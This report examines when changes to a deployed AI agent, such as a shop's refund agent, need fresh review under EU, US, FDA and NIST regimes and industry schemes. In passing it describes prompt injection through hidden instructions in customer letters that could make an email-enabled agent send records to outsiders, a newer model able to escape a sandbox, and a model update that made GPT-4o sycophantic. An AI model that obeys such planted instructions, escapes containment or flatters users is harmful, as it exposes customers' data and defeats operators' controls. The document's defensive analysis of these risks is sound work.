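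The changes in the plan have to be specific enough for the manufacturer to test, and the device has to stay within its intended use. For example, a manufacturer couldn't use a plan for heart images to turn the software into a tool for diagnosing lung disease. A manufacturer that departs from the authorized protocol generally needs a new application for that change.

### Bank supervisors leave agents out

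US supervisors expect banks to manage the risk that the statistical models they use to decide on loans and estimate losses are wrong. Guidance from 2011, SR 11-7, called for banks to validate material changes to their models. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, announced in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

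American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* reports that the new guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other AI models and, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, is aimed at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. So if a large bank's agent uses a conventional credit-scoring model, the guidance would probably cover the scoring model but not the agent that decides when to call it and what to do with the score.

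Despite the exclusion, banks can't ignore changes to their agents. *SR 26-2 lands*, by Roval AI, which sells AI products, points to the next sentence of the guidance, which says a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for systems the guidance doesn't cover. Even for covered models, supervisors won't criticize a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they may if poor risk management leads to unsafe practices or breaches of the law. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that the agencies plan to ask for public information on AI, including agents. For now, a bank that changes its agent's model has to decide for itself how much validation to do.

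### NIST's controls for changes to government systems

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes SP 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls that federal agencies use and many companies adopt voluntarily. Two of its controls deal directly with changes. Under CM-3, an organization decides which types of change it will control, reviews and approves or rejects each proposed change of those types, and keeps a record. Under CM-4, before making a change, the organization analyses how it could affect security and privacy.

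These controls apply to computer systems generally, so they can cover a new tool, a wider permission or a new model without a separate definition of AI. A related NIST publication, SP 800-37, describes when a significant change may require officials to reauthorize a system. Its examples include a new or upgraded application, a change in how the system processes personal information and a change to its security controls. An agency could reasonably treat each of the shop's three proposals as one of these changes.

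But the controls have gaps when an agency applies them to agents. CM-3 covers only the types of change the agency has chosen to control. If the agency controls software updates but not the setting that lets staff "always allow" an action, an employee can widen the agent's permissions without a review. CM-3 also would not trigger a review if a provider replaced the model behind an alias.

CM-4 also focuses on security and privacy. A new model that applies a looser standard of "reasonable wear" could cost an agency money and treat people inconsistently without affecting security or privacy. The agency would need a separate check on the quality of the agent's decisions.

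NIST has started work on guidance for agents. In August 2025 it proposed overlays that adapt SP 800-53 to several uses of AI, including single agents and groups of agents. In January 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked for public comments on the security of AI agents.

### Model, permissions or purpose

The table shows which kinds of change can bring a duty to review under each regime.

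| Regime | New model | Wider permissions | New intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 at the earliest) | If unplanned and it affects compliance | If unplanned and they affect compliance | Yes, unless planned |
| EU Code of Practice, for the most advanced models | Yes | If they materially change the risk | If it materially changes the risk |
| California's SB 53 | If new or "substantially modified" | Not expressly | Not expressly |
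| FDA, medical software | If it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless a plan covers it | Same test as for a new model | Yes, if the change is major |
| US bank guidance | Agents excluded | Agents excluded | Agents excluded |
| NIST controls | If the organization controls that type of change | If the organization controls that type of change | If it changes the system or its security or privacy impact |

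Only the Code and NIST's controls deal fairly directly with permissions. The AI Act and the FDA focus mainly on effects, which should in principle catch a dangerous new tool, but only if someone recognizes the effect first. California's test depends on what each company counts as a modified model. An agent can become much more dangerous without a change in its model or stated purpose, and a test based on purpose alone would miss this.

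### The refund agent's three changes

None of the shop's proposals would require a conformity assessment under the AI Act, even after December 2027, because handling refunds is not among the listed high-risk uses. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* summarizes the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, which base the classification on a system's intended purpose, regardless of human involvement. The agent therefore wouldn't become high-risk merely because staff stopped checking its work. A shop also couldn't avoid the classification by splitting a high-risk task among several agents, because under the draft guidelines it would apply to the combined system.

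The classification could change if the shop gave the agent a different job. Suppose it asked the agent to rate customers' credit and decide who may pay in instalments. The agent might use the same model and the same customer records, but it would probably become high-risk, and the shop would have to carry out a conformity assessment. After that, all three of the original proposals would matter:

- An email tool could weaken the agent's cybersecurity, because a hidden instruction could then send records to an outsider.
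- A new model could change the accuracy of its credit decisions.
- Removing the staff would affect human oversight, which is itself one of the Act's requirements.

The third change would be the most likely to count as a substantial modification. Whether the other two count would depend more on test results and on what the shop had planned in its first assessment.

The AI Act's disclosure duty could also apply to the current refund agent. Since August 2026, the Act has required providers to make sure that people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious. While staff read and send every reply, the shop can argue that customers are dealing with staff. If the agent starts sending its own replies, the shop will probably have to tell customers that they are dealing with AI.

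Adding the email tool could require a review under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, even though the AI Act's high-risk rules would not cover the change. Under the GDPR, a company must assess the impact on privacy before it processes personal data in a way that is likely to create a high risk for people, and must review that assessment where necessary if the risk changes. If the shop's agent needed such an assessment at launch, letting it send customer records to any address would be a strong reason to review the assessment.

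The legal duty for the new model would fall mainly on its developer. If the model is advanced enough, the developer must assess it under the EU's rules for general-purpose models and may have to publish a report under SB 53. Neither duty covers how the model reads the shop's refund policy. A US bank that made the same three changes to a similar agent would find no specific answer in the new model-risk guidance on whether they require a new review. A federal agency would have to consider all three under NIST's controls if it had placed those types of change under configuration control.

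### Approving a range of changes in advance

The main argument for advance approval is that AI software needs repeated adjustment, as the National Law Review notes in its account of the FDA's guidance. If every adjustment needs a full review, a manufacturer may delay improvements or leave a known fault in place while it prepares an application. With a plan, the manufacturer and the regulator settle the hardest questions at the start by agreeing on what may change and what evidence will be enough. They also set the tests before anyone has seen the results.

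The shop could write a similar plan. It might allow moves to newer versions of the same model, with the same tools and permissions, provided that each version matches staff decisions on at least 95% of past requests, withstands 300 attack runs and is released to 5% of customers first. An agent on Google's Flash models would have needed three reviews between May and September 2026 to keep up with the newest version. With a plan, the shop would need only one review, of the plan itself, and would run the same tests on each of the three versions.

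This works less well for agents than for ultrasound software, because changes to agents are hard to describe beforehand. The ultrasound manufacturer retrains its own software for a purpose it has chosen, so it can describe the change and predict most of its effects. The shop gets a model that another company trained for thousands of uses, so it can write "a newer version" in its plan but can't know which abilities that version will have. For example, a plan written for GPT-5.6 Sol might have relied on a sandbox that GPT-6 Astra could escape.

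The plan could require tests for new abilities as well as old mistakes, but whoever writes it would have to guess which abilities might appear. New tools are even harder to cover because the agent can combine each one with tools it already has. Allowing "additional communication tools" would be too vague to test, and a list of every tool and combination would soon be out of date.

Even a well-described change can cause problems outside the system that the plan covers. CERRE gives the example of a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery, and others use that score to advise on anaesthetic doses and to decide when to raise an alarm after surgery. The first system's provider recalibrates it on newer patient data, as its plan allows, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. But the same score now means something slightly different, so the unchanged alarm system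 may become less reliable. An agent that passes its results to other agents could cause the same problem after an update that met every condition in its plan.

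## Should these changes pass the same review as a new feature?

The law lets the shop decide how much review each of its three changes needs. Some proposals would repeat an agent's approval tests after every model change. Others would match the review to the risk of the change, and there is also a reasonable case for letting routine upgrades through quickly. The most defensible approach is to hold a change to the same standard as a new feature, but require the shop to repeat only the parts of the review whose evidence no longer holds.

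### A full review every time

The argument for repeating every test is that a team can't tell in advance which changes matter, and the people deciding whether to skip tests are usually the ones who want the new version. A rule without exceptions takes that decision away from them.

*Recursive Governance* proposes such a rule for financial institutions. When the provider changes an agent's model, the institution would immediately suspend the agent, discard its record of the agent's normal reasoning, and rerun the approval tests. The agent would resume operating only after passing. The institution could not waive this for agents in the two highest of three risk tiers. A change to the agent's standing instructions would also trigger the tests.

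The tiers come from a score. The operator rates the agent's potential harm from 1 to 10 and its autonomy from 1 to 5, then adds points for its tools:

score = 0.6 × (harm × autonomy) + 0.4 × tools

A tool counts for 0.5 points if it only reads internal data and 5 if it takes irreversible actions, and the total for all tools is capped at 20. An agent that scores below 15.2 overall is in the lowest tier, and one that scores 28.5 or more is in the highest. The refund agent's four reading tools, drafting tool and refund tool come to 9.5 points. If the shop rates the agent's harm at 5 and its autonomy at 3, the agent scores 12.8 and falls in the lowest tier. Those two ratings are only plausible guesses.

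Adding the email tool would raise the agent's score to 14.8, still in the lowest tier. Letting the agent send its own replies all night, with autonomy scored at 5, would raise it to 19.8, in the middle tier. Because the score counts each tool separately, it doesn't reflect that the email tool, combined with access to customer records and messages from strangers, gives attackers a way to steal data. Agents in the lowest tier need only an output check, while those in the highest need prompt injection tests, so the shop could add the email tool without having to run those tests.

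Suspension makes most sense when the model has already changed, for example because the provider pointed an alias to a new version. In a planned upgrade, the old version can keep working while the shop tests the new one, so suspending the agent would only give staff more letters to answer. The evidence for the proposal is also limited. It comes from a simulation of 17 agents that used synthetic data and no language model, and it doesn't measure whether suspending agents prevents harm.

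*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives better evidence for strict review. It describes a short instruction that Anthropic added to Claude Code in April 2026, which told the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and to keep final answers within 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had found no regressions. After the release, Anthropic removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. It withdrew the instruction four days after releasing it.

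The same episode shows that a full review can fail. Another change was meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, it cleared the reasoning on every later turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. If the shop repeats its launch review after every change without adding new cases, it will keep missing the same problems.

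### Review in proportion to the change

AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* warns that heavy approval slows routine work and that teams bypass it in emergencies. It sorts changes into three tiers:

- Minor wording edits and logging changes need only automated tests.
- New tool integrations, structural changes to instructions and adjustments to model parameters also need peer review.
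- Model changes, new categories of tool, greater autonomy and changes to safety filters need automated tests and approval from several people, including a technical lead and a business owner.

Automated tests run first, so nobody reviews a version that fails them. If an approver doesn't respond in time, a low-risk change can go through automatically, while a riskier one goes to a backup approver.

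These tiers are a good starting point, but a new tool in a familiar category isn't always safer than a new model. Suppose an agent reads customers' letters, checks stock and emails suppliers, and the shop adds a tool for looking up customer records. The agent can now access private data as well as read untrusted mail and send messages outside the shop, which completes the lethal trifecta. Yet the tool would seem to be an ordinary integration that a colleague can approve, because the agent already has lookup tools. Moving the same agent to the next minor model version would need the technical lead and the business owner, even if it changed only a few decisions in a hundred. Reviewers should therefore classify a tool by the combination of capabilities it gives the agent.

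It can be hard to tell which wording edits are minor. Claude Code's length limit might well have counted as one, and peer review probably wouldn't have helped, because the instruction looks harmless. Broader automated tests found the fault. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's standing instructions, and adds a waiting period and a gradual release if a change might make the model less capable. Automated tests alone can be enough for wording edits, but only if they cover much more than the edit was meant to affect.

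AWS's tiers also don't mention updates to tools the agent already has. In *SchemaCaps*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) studied 604 releases of 39 public MCP servers, the programs that supply tools to agents. They compared each tool's schema, the machine-readable description of the inputs it accepts, from one release to the next. In 580 cases the schema changed but every old call remained valid, so a developer would normally consider the update compatible. In 412 of those (71%), the tool accepted inputs it had not accepted before.

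Many of these additions were harmless, but at least 76 updates added or widened an input that controls something like where data goes or how a command runs. In one, a tool for running typed commands gained an input for choosing the command interpreter, so a company that had restricted the commands for one interpreter could no longer rely on that restriction. The serious cases came from a few servers, so the study shows that the problem exists but doesn't measure how common it is.

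Ameur and colleagues also examined eight products that connect agents to tools or scan those tools. They found none that asked for fresh approval when a schema widened, though they couldn't determine the behaviour of two.

Requiring new approval after every change would burden operators. Over the 21 months of releases, a rule that required approval for any change to an existing tool's definition would have produced 2,004 requests. Ameur and colleagues' rule, which requires approval only if the tool might accept something new, would have produced 645, and they warn that even this many would encourage people to approve without looking. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, also cautions that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. A rule that triggers fewer requests may therefore protect an operator better than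 a stricter one. Neither rule would detect a change in what a supplier's server does if the tool's definition stayed the same.

### Review by authority, or by evidence

Another way to sort changes is by how much authority the agent has afterwards. FedScoop's *Federal AI needs an authority ladder before agents get the keys* (2026) is an opinion piece by Gleb Tsipursky, who runs a consultancy that helps organizations adopt AI. It proposes three levels of authority for US agencies. At the lowest, AI only advises. At the middle, agents take reversible actions in tightly limited settings. At the top, agents can, for example, run code in live systems, write to outsiders without review, or make decisions with financial consequences. An agency would need an independent evaluation before allowing this top level.

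Each agent would also have an authority statement listing its credentials, network reach, data access, ways of contacting outsiders and the actions it can take without approval. Officials would approve increases in authority as deliberately as they approve access to sensitive systems. This would catch changes made without a release, such as a user switching an action to "always allow", if somebody updates the statement.

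The levels are too coarse for the refund agent, which arguably belongs at the top level already because it issues refunds. An independent evaluation would be excessive for a $50 limit. The authority statement would be more useful to the shop, but it would stay the same after a model upgrade, even if the new model could escape its sandbox and the old one couldn't.

The table shows how the three proposals would treat the shop's changes.

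| Proposed change | *Recursive Governance* | AWS | FedScoop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email to any address | Stays in the lowest tier | Technical lead and business owner if it counts as a new category of tool, otherwise peer review | Approval for an increase in authority |
| Newer model | Suspension and new tests, though the shop might get a waiver | Technical lead and business owner | No increase in authority |
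| All day without staff | Moves to the middle tier | Technical lead and business owner | Approval for an increase in authority |

Of the three schemes, only AWS's would reliably bring in senior people for the last two changes. AWS also suggests classifying each change by business impact as well as technical scope. This would help with the email tool, because a technically simple integration would get a full review if it affected privacy compliance.

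A more precise rule bases review on the evidence behind the agent's current permissions. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes recording which evidence supports each permission and which conditions that evidence assumes. If a change breaks one of those conditions, software reassesses only the permissions that depend on it.

Shajari gives the example of a trading agent tested under ordinary market conditions. A severe disruption could make those tests irrelevant even though the agent hasn't changed. The system might then lower the agent's trading limits, require human approval or let the agent only make recommendations, and restore its authority when new evidence justified it. In Shajari's test scenarios with a simulated broker, the software responded as designed. That shows the mechanism can work in one setting, but not that it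 prevents harm in practice.

Reusing evidence from an earlier review requires someone to know what that evidence assumed. The shop's first review may never have recorded that staff would read every draft, because everyone took it for granted. An operator can partly solve this problem by making the full review the default. Whoever proposes a change would then have to explain why each piece of old evidence still applies, and anything they couldn't explain would need new tests.

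### The case for fast upgrades

An upgrade can make an agent safer, so a slow review can also cause harm. Suppose the shop's old model makes mistakes in 4% of letters and the new one would in 3%. At 200 letters a day, a month's delay means about 60 extra bad drafts, and about 15 of them would reach customers if staff caught three-quarters. The delay would do more harm if the new model were much better at respecting limits, as GPT-6 Astra was in OpenAI's tests. But the shop can't know whether the new model is better at the shop's work until it has compared the two.

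Operators also can't keep an old model indefinitely. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company told developers on 23 November 2026 that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 in 60 days, on 22 January 2027, and recommended moving to Opus 5.5.

Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, studied thousands of GitHub code changes that moved software off retired models. An estimated 82% of these migrations came after the shutdown date, and the median was 39 days late. Migrations were less often late when developers had longer notice. For Anthropic's models, with 60 to 114 days' notice, 89% were late, compared with 13% for an OpenAI service with a year's notice. Moving off the OpenAI service also required rewriting code, which may have encouraged people to plan.

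Only 4.5% of the messages describing these changes mentioned an evaluation or regression tests. Some developers probably tested without saying so, and some of the late changes only cleaned up software that no longer used the model. Still, many teams seem to replace a model because it has stopped working, which leaves little time to check the new one.

According to Microsoft, customers of its Azure cloud service can have a model upgraded automatically when the old version retires. If they turn off automatic upgrades, their software stops working on that date. Automatic upgrades avoid this outage but put an untested model into use. Microsoft gives at least two weeks' notice before a new version becomes the default, and customers can switch back until the old one retires.

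GitLab, which makes software for developers, allows one to two weeks in its *Model Migration Process* for moving a feature to a newer model from the same provider, including tests and a staged release. It allows one to two months for a new provider or a major version with breaking changes. It also aims to finish two to four weeks before the old model is retired. With 60 days' notice, that leaves 32 to 46 days, which is plenty for a simple upgrade but may be too short for a complex one. For Opus 4.5, GitLab's target would fall between 25 December and 8 January, when a shop is likely to be busy with holiday returns.

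A company can speed up later migrations by keeping its tests. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how Verint, a customer-service software company, replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a system that answers 5.3 million questions a month. Verint faces such a replacement roughly every 12 months. It used the old model as the standard for comparing eleven models that had already passed its checks on matters such as privacy, bias and cost.

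Two of the eleven models couldn't reliably produce the required output format. Verint dropped three more because it couldn't show that they were more accurate than the old model, and another for being too slow. Claude 4.5 Haiku, from the same family as the old model, improved accuracy the most but cost more and wasn't available in every region Verint needed. Verint chose two models from other companies. Both were more accurate than the old model in its tests, and Verint expected lower costs.

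Three people graded a sample of answers by hand to measure how often the automated grader was wrong. They need to do this only once for each set of test questions, so the next migration should take less work. The samples were small, with 51 questions from Verint's own set. The grading measured answer quality, so an agent that acts through tools would also need safety tests.

The remaining argument for speed is that people avoid slow reviews. AWS warns that a heavy process can lead to an informal "shadow process" for urgent changes, with no record of who approved what. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *OpenAI needs a faster review funnel already approved apps*, one developer had waited almost two months for approval of a small interface fix. Another was putting off minor improvements because approval might take 90 days. An OpenAI employee replied that approved apps should now be published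 much faster, asked developers to report waits of more than a week, and said the company had slowed publication to reduce risk while it rebuilt its systems. These few complaints come from a self-selected group, but they show how a review can delay fixes for known faults.

Even a changed tool description previously needed a new version and another review, according to a reply to jbrodriguez in *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*. OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* explains that the company now scans the server behind each published plugin (an add-on that can give ChatGPT new tools) every day. Eligible changes to existing tools go live after automated checks. New tools stay unavailable until OpenAI approves them, and if it holds back an update, the old definition of the tool stays in use.

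The shop could copy this arrangement, which would let routine changes through quickly and delay new abilities. Automatic checks might still pass a tool update that widens what the agent can do, so the shop should add a check like Ameur and colleagues' for any tool that can send, spend or delete.

These arguments support starting the tests earlier and keeping them ready, not skipping them. The shop should test a new model when it comes out instead of waiting for the provider to announce the old one's retirement. It should also set a deadline for its reviewers and have a short emergency route. If a change takes that route, the shop would still have to test it within a few days or reverse it.

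### Small changes that add up

A proportionate process can let an agent change a lot through steps that each look minor. If the shop lets a colleague approve any increase in the refund limit of up to 20%, five increases of 20% would raise the limit from $50 to about $124. Similarly, if each new model may agree with staff up to one percentage point less often than the last, four upgrades could reduce agreement from 96% to 92%.

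The shop can prevent this by comparing every change with the last configuration that passed a full review, not with the previous version. The 20% allowance would then run out at $60. For tool inputs, the shop can use a simpler rule that no automatic update may widen them. Ameur and colleagues proved that a series of updates that each follow this rule can't widen the inputs either, assuming the software checks each step correctly. Scores on test requests vary too much by chance for a rule that allows no decline, so they need the fixed comparison.

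Changes can also interact. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o with several improvements, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI initially judged that together they may have made the model more sycophantic, or too eager to please users. In the Claude Code case, Anthropic made three changes that affected different users at different times. Together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline, which was hard at first to distinguish from the usual variation in user feedback.

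A company can change its refund policy without touching the agent, and the agent will keep applying the old one. The shop therefore also needs a periodic review of the whole agent. AWS suggests checking regularly, for example every quarter, whether an agent still fits current business processes, policies and regulations.

The review would start from a list of what makes up the agent. Ge and colleagues include prompts, tools, permissions and approval policies in such a list, and note that identifying these items is separate from deciding what evidence justifies a release. The shop would compare today's list with the one it last approved in full, remove tools the agent no longer needs, and rerun the past requests and the attacks on the current agent. Reviewers would then decide whether they would approve this agent if someone proposed it today. A fixed date is useful because nobody has to notice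 that the changes have become significant, but an agent that changes every week may need the review sooner.

### Deciding the refund agent's three changes

The following procedure combines AWS's tiers, Shajari's focus on evidence and the FedScoop proposal on authority. It is not an established standard, and nobody has tested the combination. For each change, the shop identifies the earlier evidence that no longer holds, chooses who must sign, and decides beforehand what would make it reverse the change.

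| Change | Evidence that no longer holds | Who signs | What triggers rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email to any address | The security and privacy reviews, which relied on the agent being unable to send anything | Technical lead, security reviewer, and the person responsible for customer data | One message to an unapproved address, or one disclosure of another customer's data |
| Newer model | The 480 agreements with staff, the list of known mistakes and every attack test | Technical lead and the manager responsible for refund policy | One disclosure or unauthorized action, or clearly more staff corrections than the tests predicted |
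| All day without staff | Every estimate that assumed staff would catch mistakes | Technical lead, security reviewer and head of customer service | One disclosure, refunds reaching the daily limit, or too many mistakes in a daily sample |

The shop should refuse to add the email tool as proposed. The old security evidence no longer applies, because an attacker who hides instructions in a letter could now have customer records sent anywhere. The old evidence on refund decisions and the $50 limit still largely applies, although a quick replay should confirm that the extra tool hasn't changed the agent's ordinary decisions.

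A narrower version could pass. The email system would allow messages only to the customer whose request is open, at the address on the original order, and the records tool would show only that customer's details. Messages to anyone else would need staff approval. Before release, the shop would run test attacks on each new pairing of a reading tool with the email tool.

Rollback here means withdrawing the permission and stopping any messages already waiting to be sent. Shajari describes a case where the system approves and queues an order, and then the agent's authority is reduced. A worker program that treats the order as already approved would still carry it out. The email system should therefore check the agent's current permission when it sends each message.

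The shop should approve the newer model if it passes. The payment system's limit and the restrictions on each tool still hold, as long as they are enforced outside the model. But if a previous reviewer accepted a weak restriction because the old model never tried to get around it, the shop has to test that restriction again.

The shop would replay the past requests on the old and new models, and the refund manager would read every new mistake. The manager has to sign because a new model can in effect change the refund policy. If the shop has already agreed on a plan for upgrades within the same model family, the two signers can quickly confirm that the results met the plan. Results outside the plan would require the fuller discussion.

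The shop should upgrade while the old model is still available so that it can switch back. Once the old model is no longer available, the fallback is to stop automatic refunds and have staff handle them.

If the provider changes the model without warning, the shop can block the refund tool until the tests are complete instead of suspending the whole agent. The agent can keep drafting in the meantime, since staff read every draft. This keeps the main benefit of suspension, which is that an untested model can't spend money, without leaving 200 letters a day unanswered.

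If the agent would work overnight without staff, the shop should approve the longer hours but not let it send anything unsupervised. Its drafts and refunds would wait for staff to check them in the morning. The model's test results still apply to the quality of its drafts. But the estimate that only five of its 20 mistakes would reach customers depends entirely on staff checking its work, and the shop also relies on those checks to know how often the agent makes mistakes.

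If the shop later wants the agent to send replies without a staff check, it could begin with one simple kind of request, such as questions about delivery dates. It would update the instructions to tell the agent that nobody will check its replies before they are sent, and have the payment system enforce a daily limit on total refunds. Each day, staff would read a random 50 of the sent replies. If the agent normally makes mistakes in 4% of replies, six or more replies with mistakes would appear in the sample by chance on only about one day in 70, so that would be a reasonable threshold for restoring the staff check. Staff would also restore it immediately if the agent disclosed another customer's data.

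The head of customer service should sign because they accept that some mistakes will reach customers. The security reviewer must also sign because an agent that sends its own replies has gained an external channel.

The shop should upgrade the model first, while staff still read every reply, then add the restricted email tool once results are stable, and allow unsupervised sending last. If it made all three changes in one week and complaints rose, it would struggle to find the cause, as Anthropic did with Claude Code.

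With all three changes as originally proposed, the agent would read strangers' letters and customer records, write to any address and work unsupervised, on a model that none of the launch tests covered. Very little of the first review would still apply, apart from the tests of the payment limit. The shop should give the agent the full review for a new feature, even if it has already approved each change separately.
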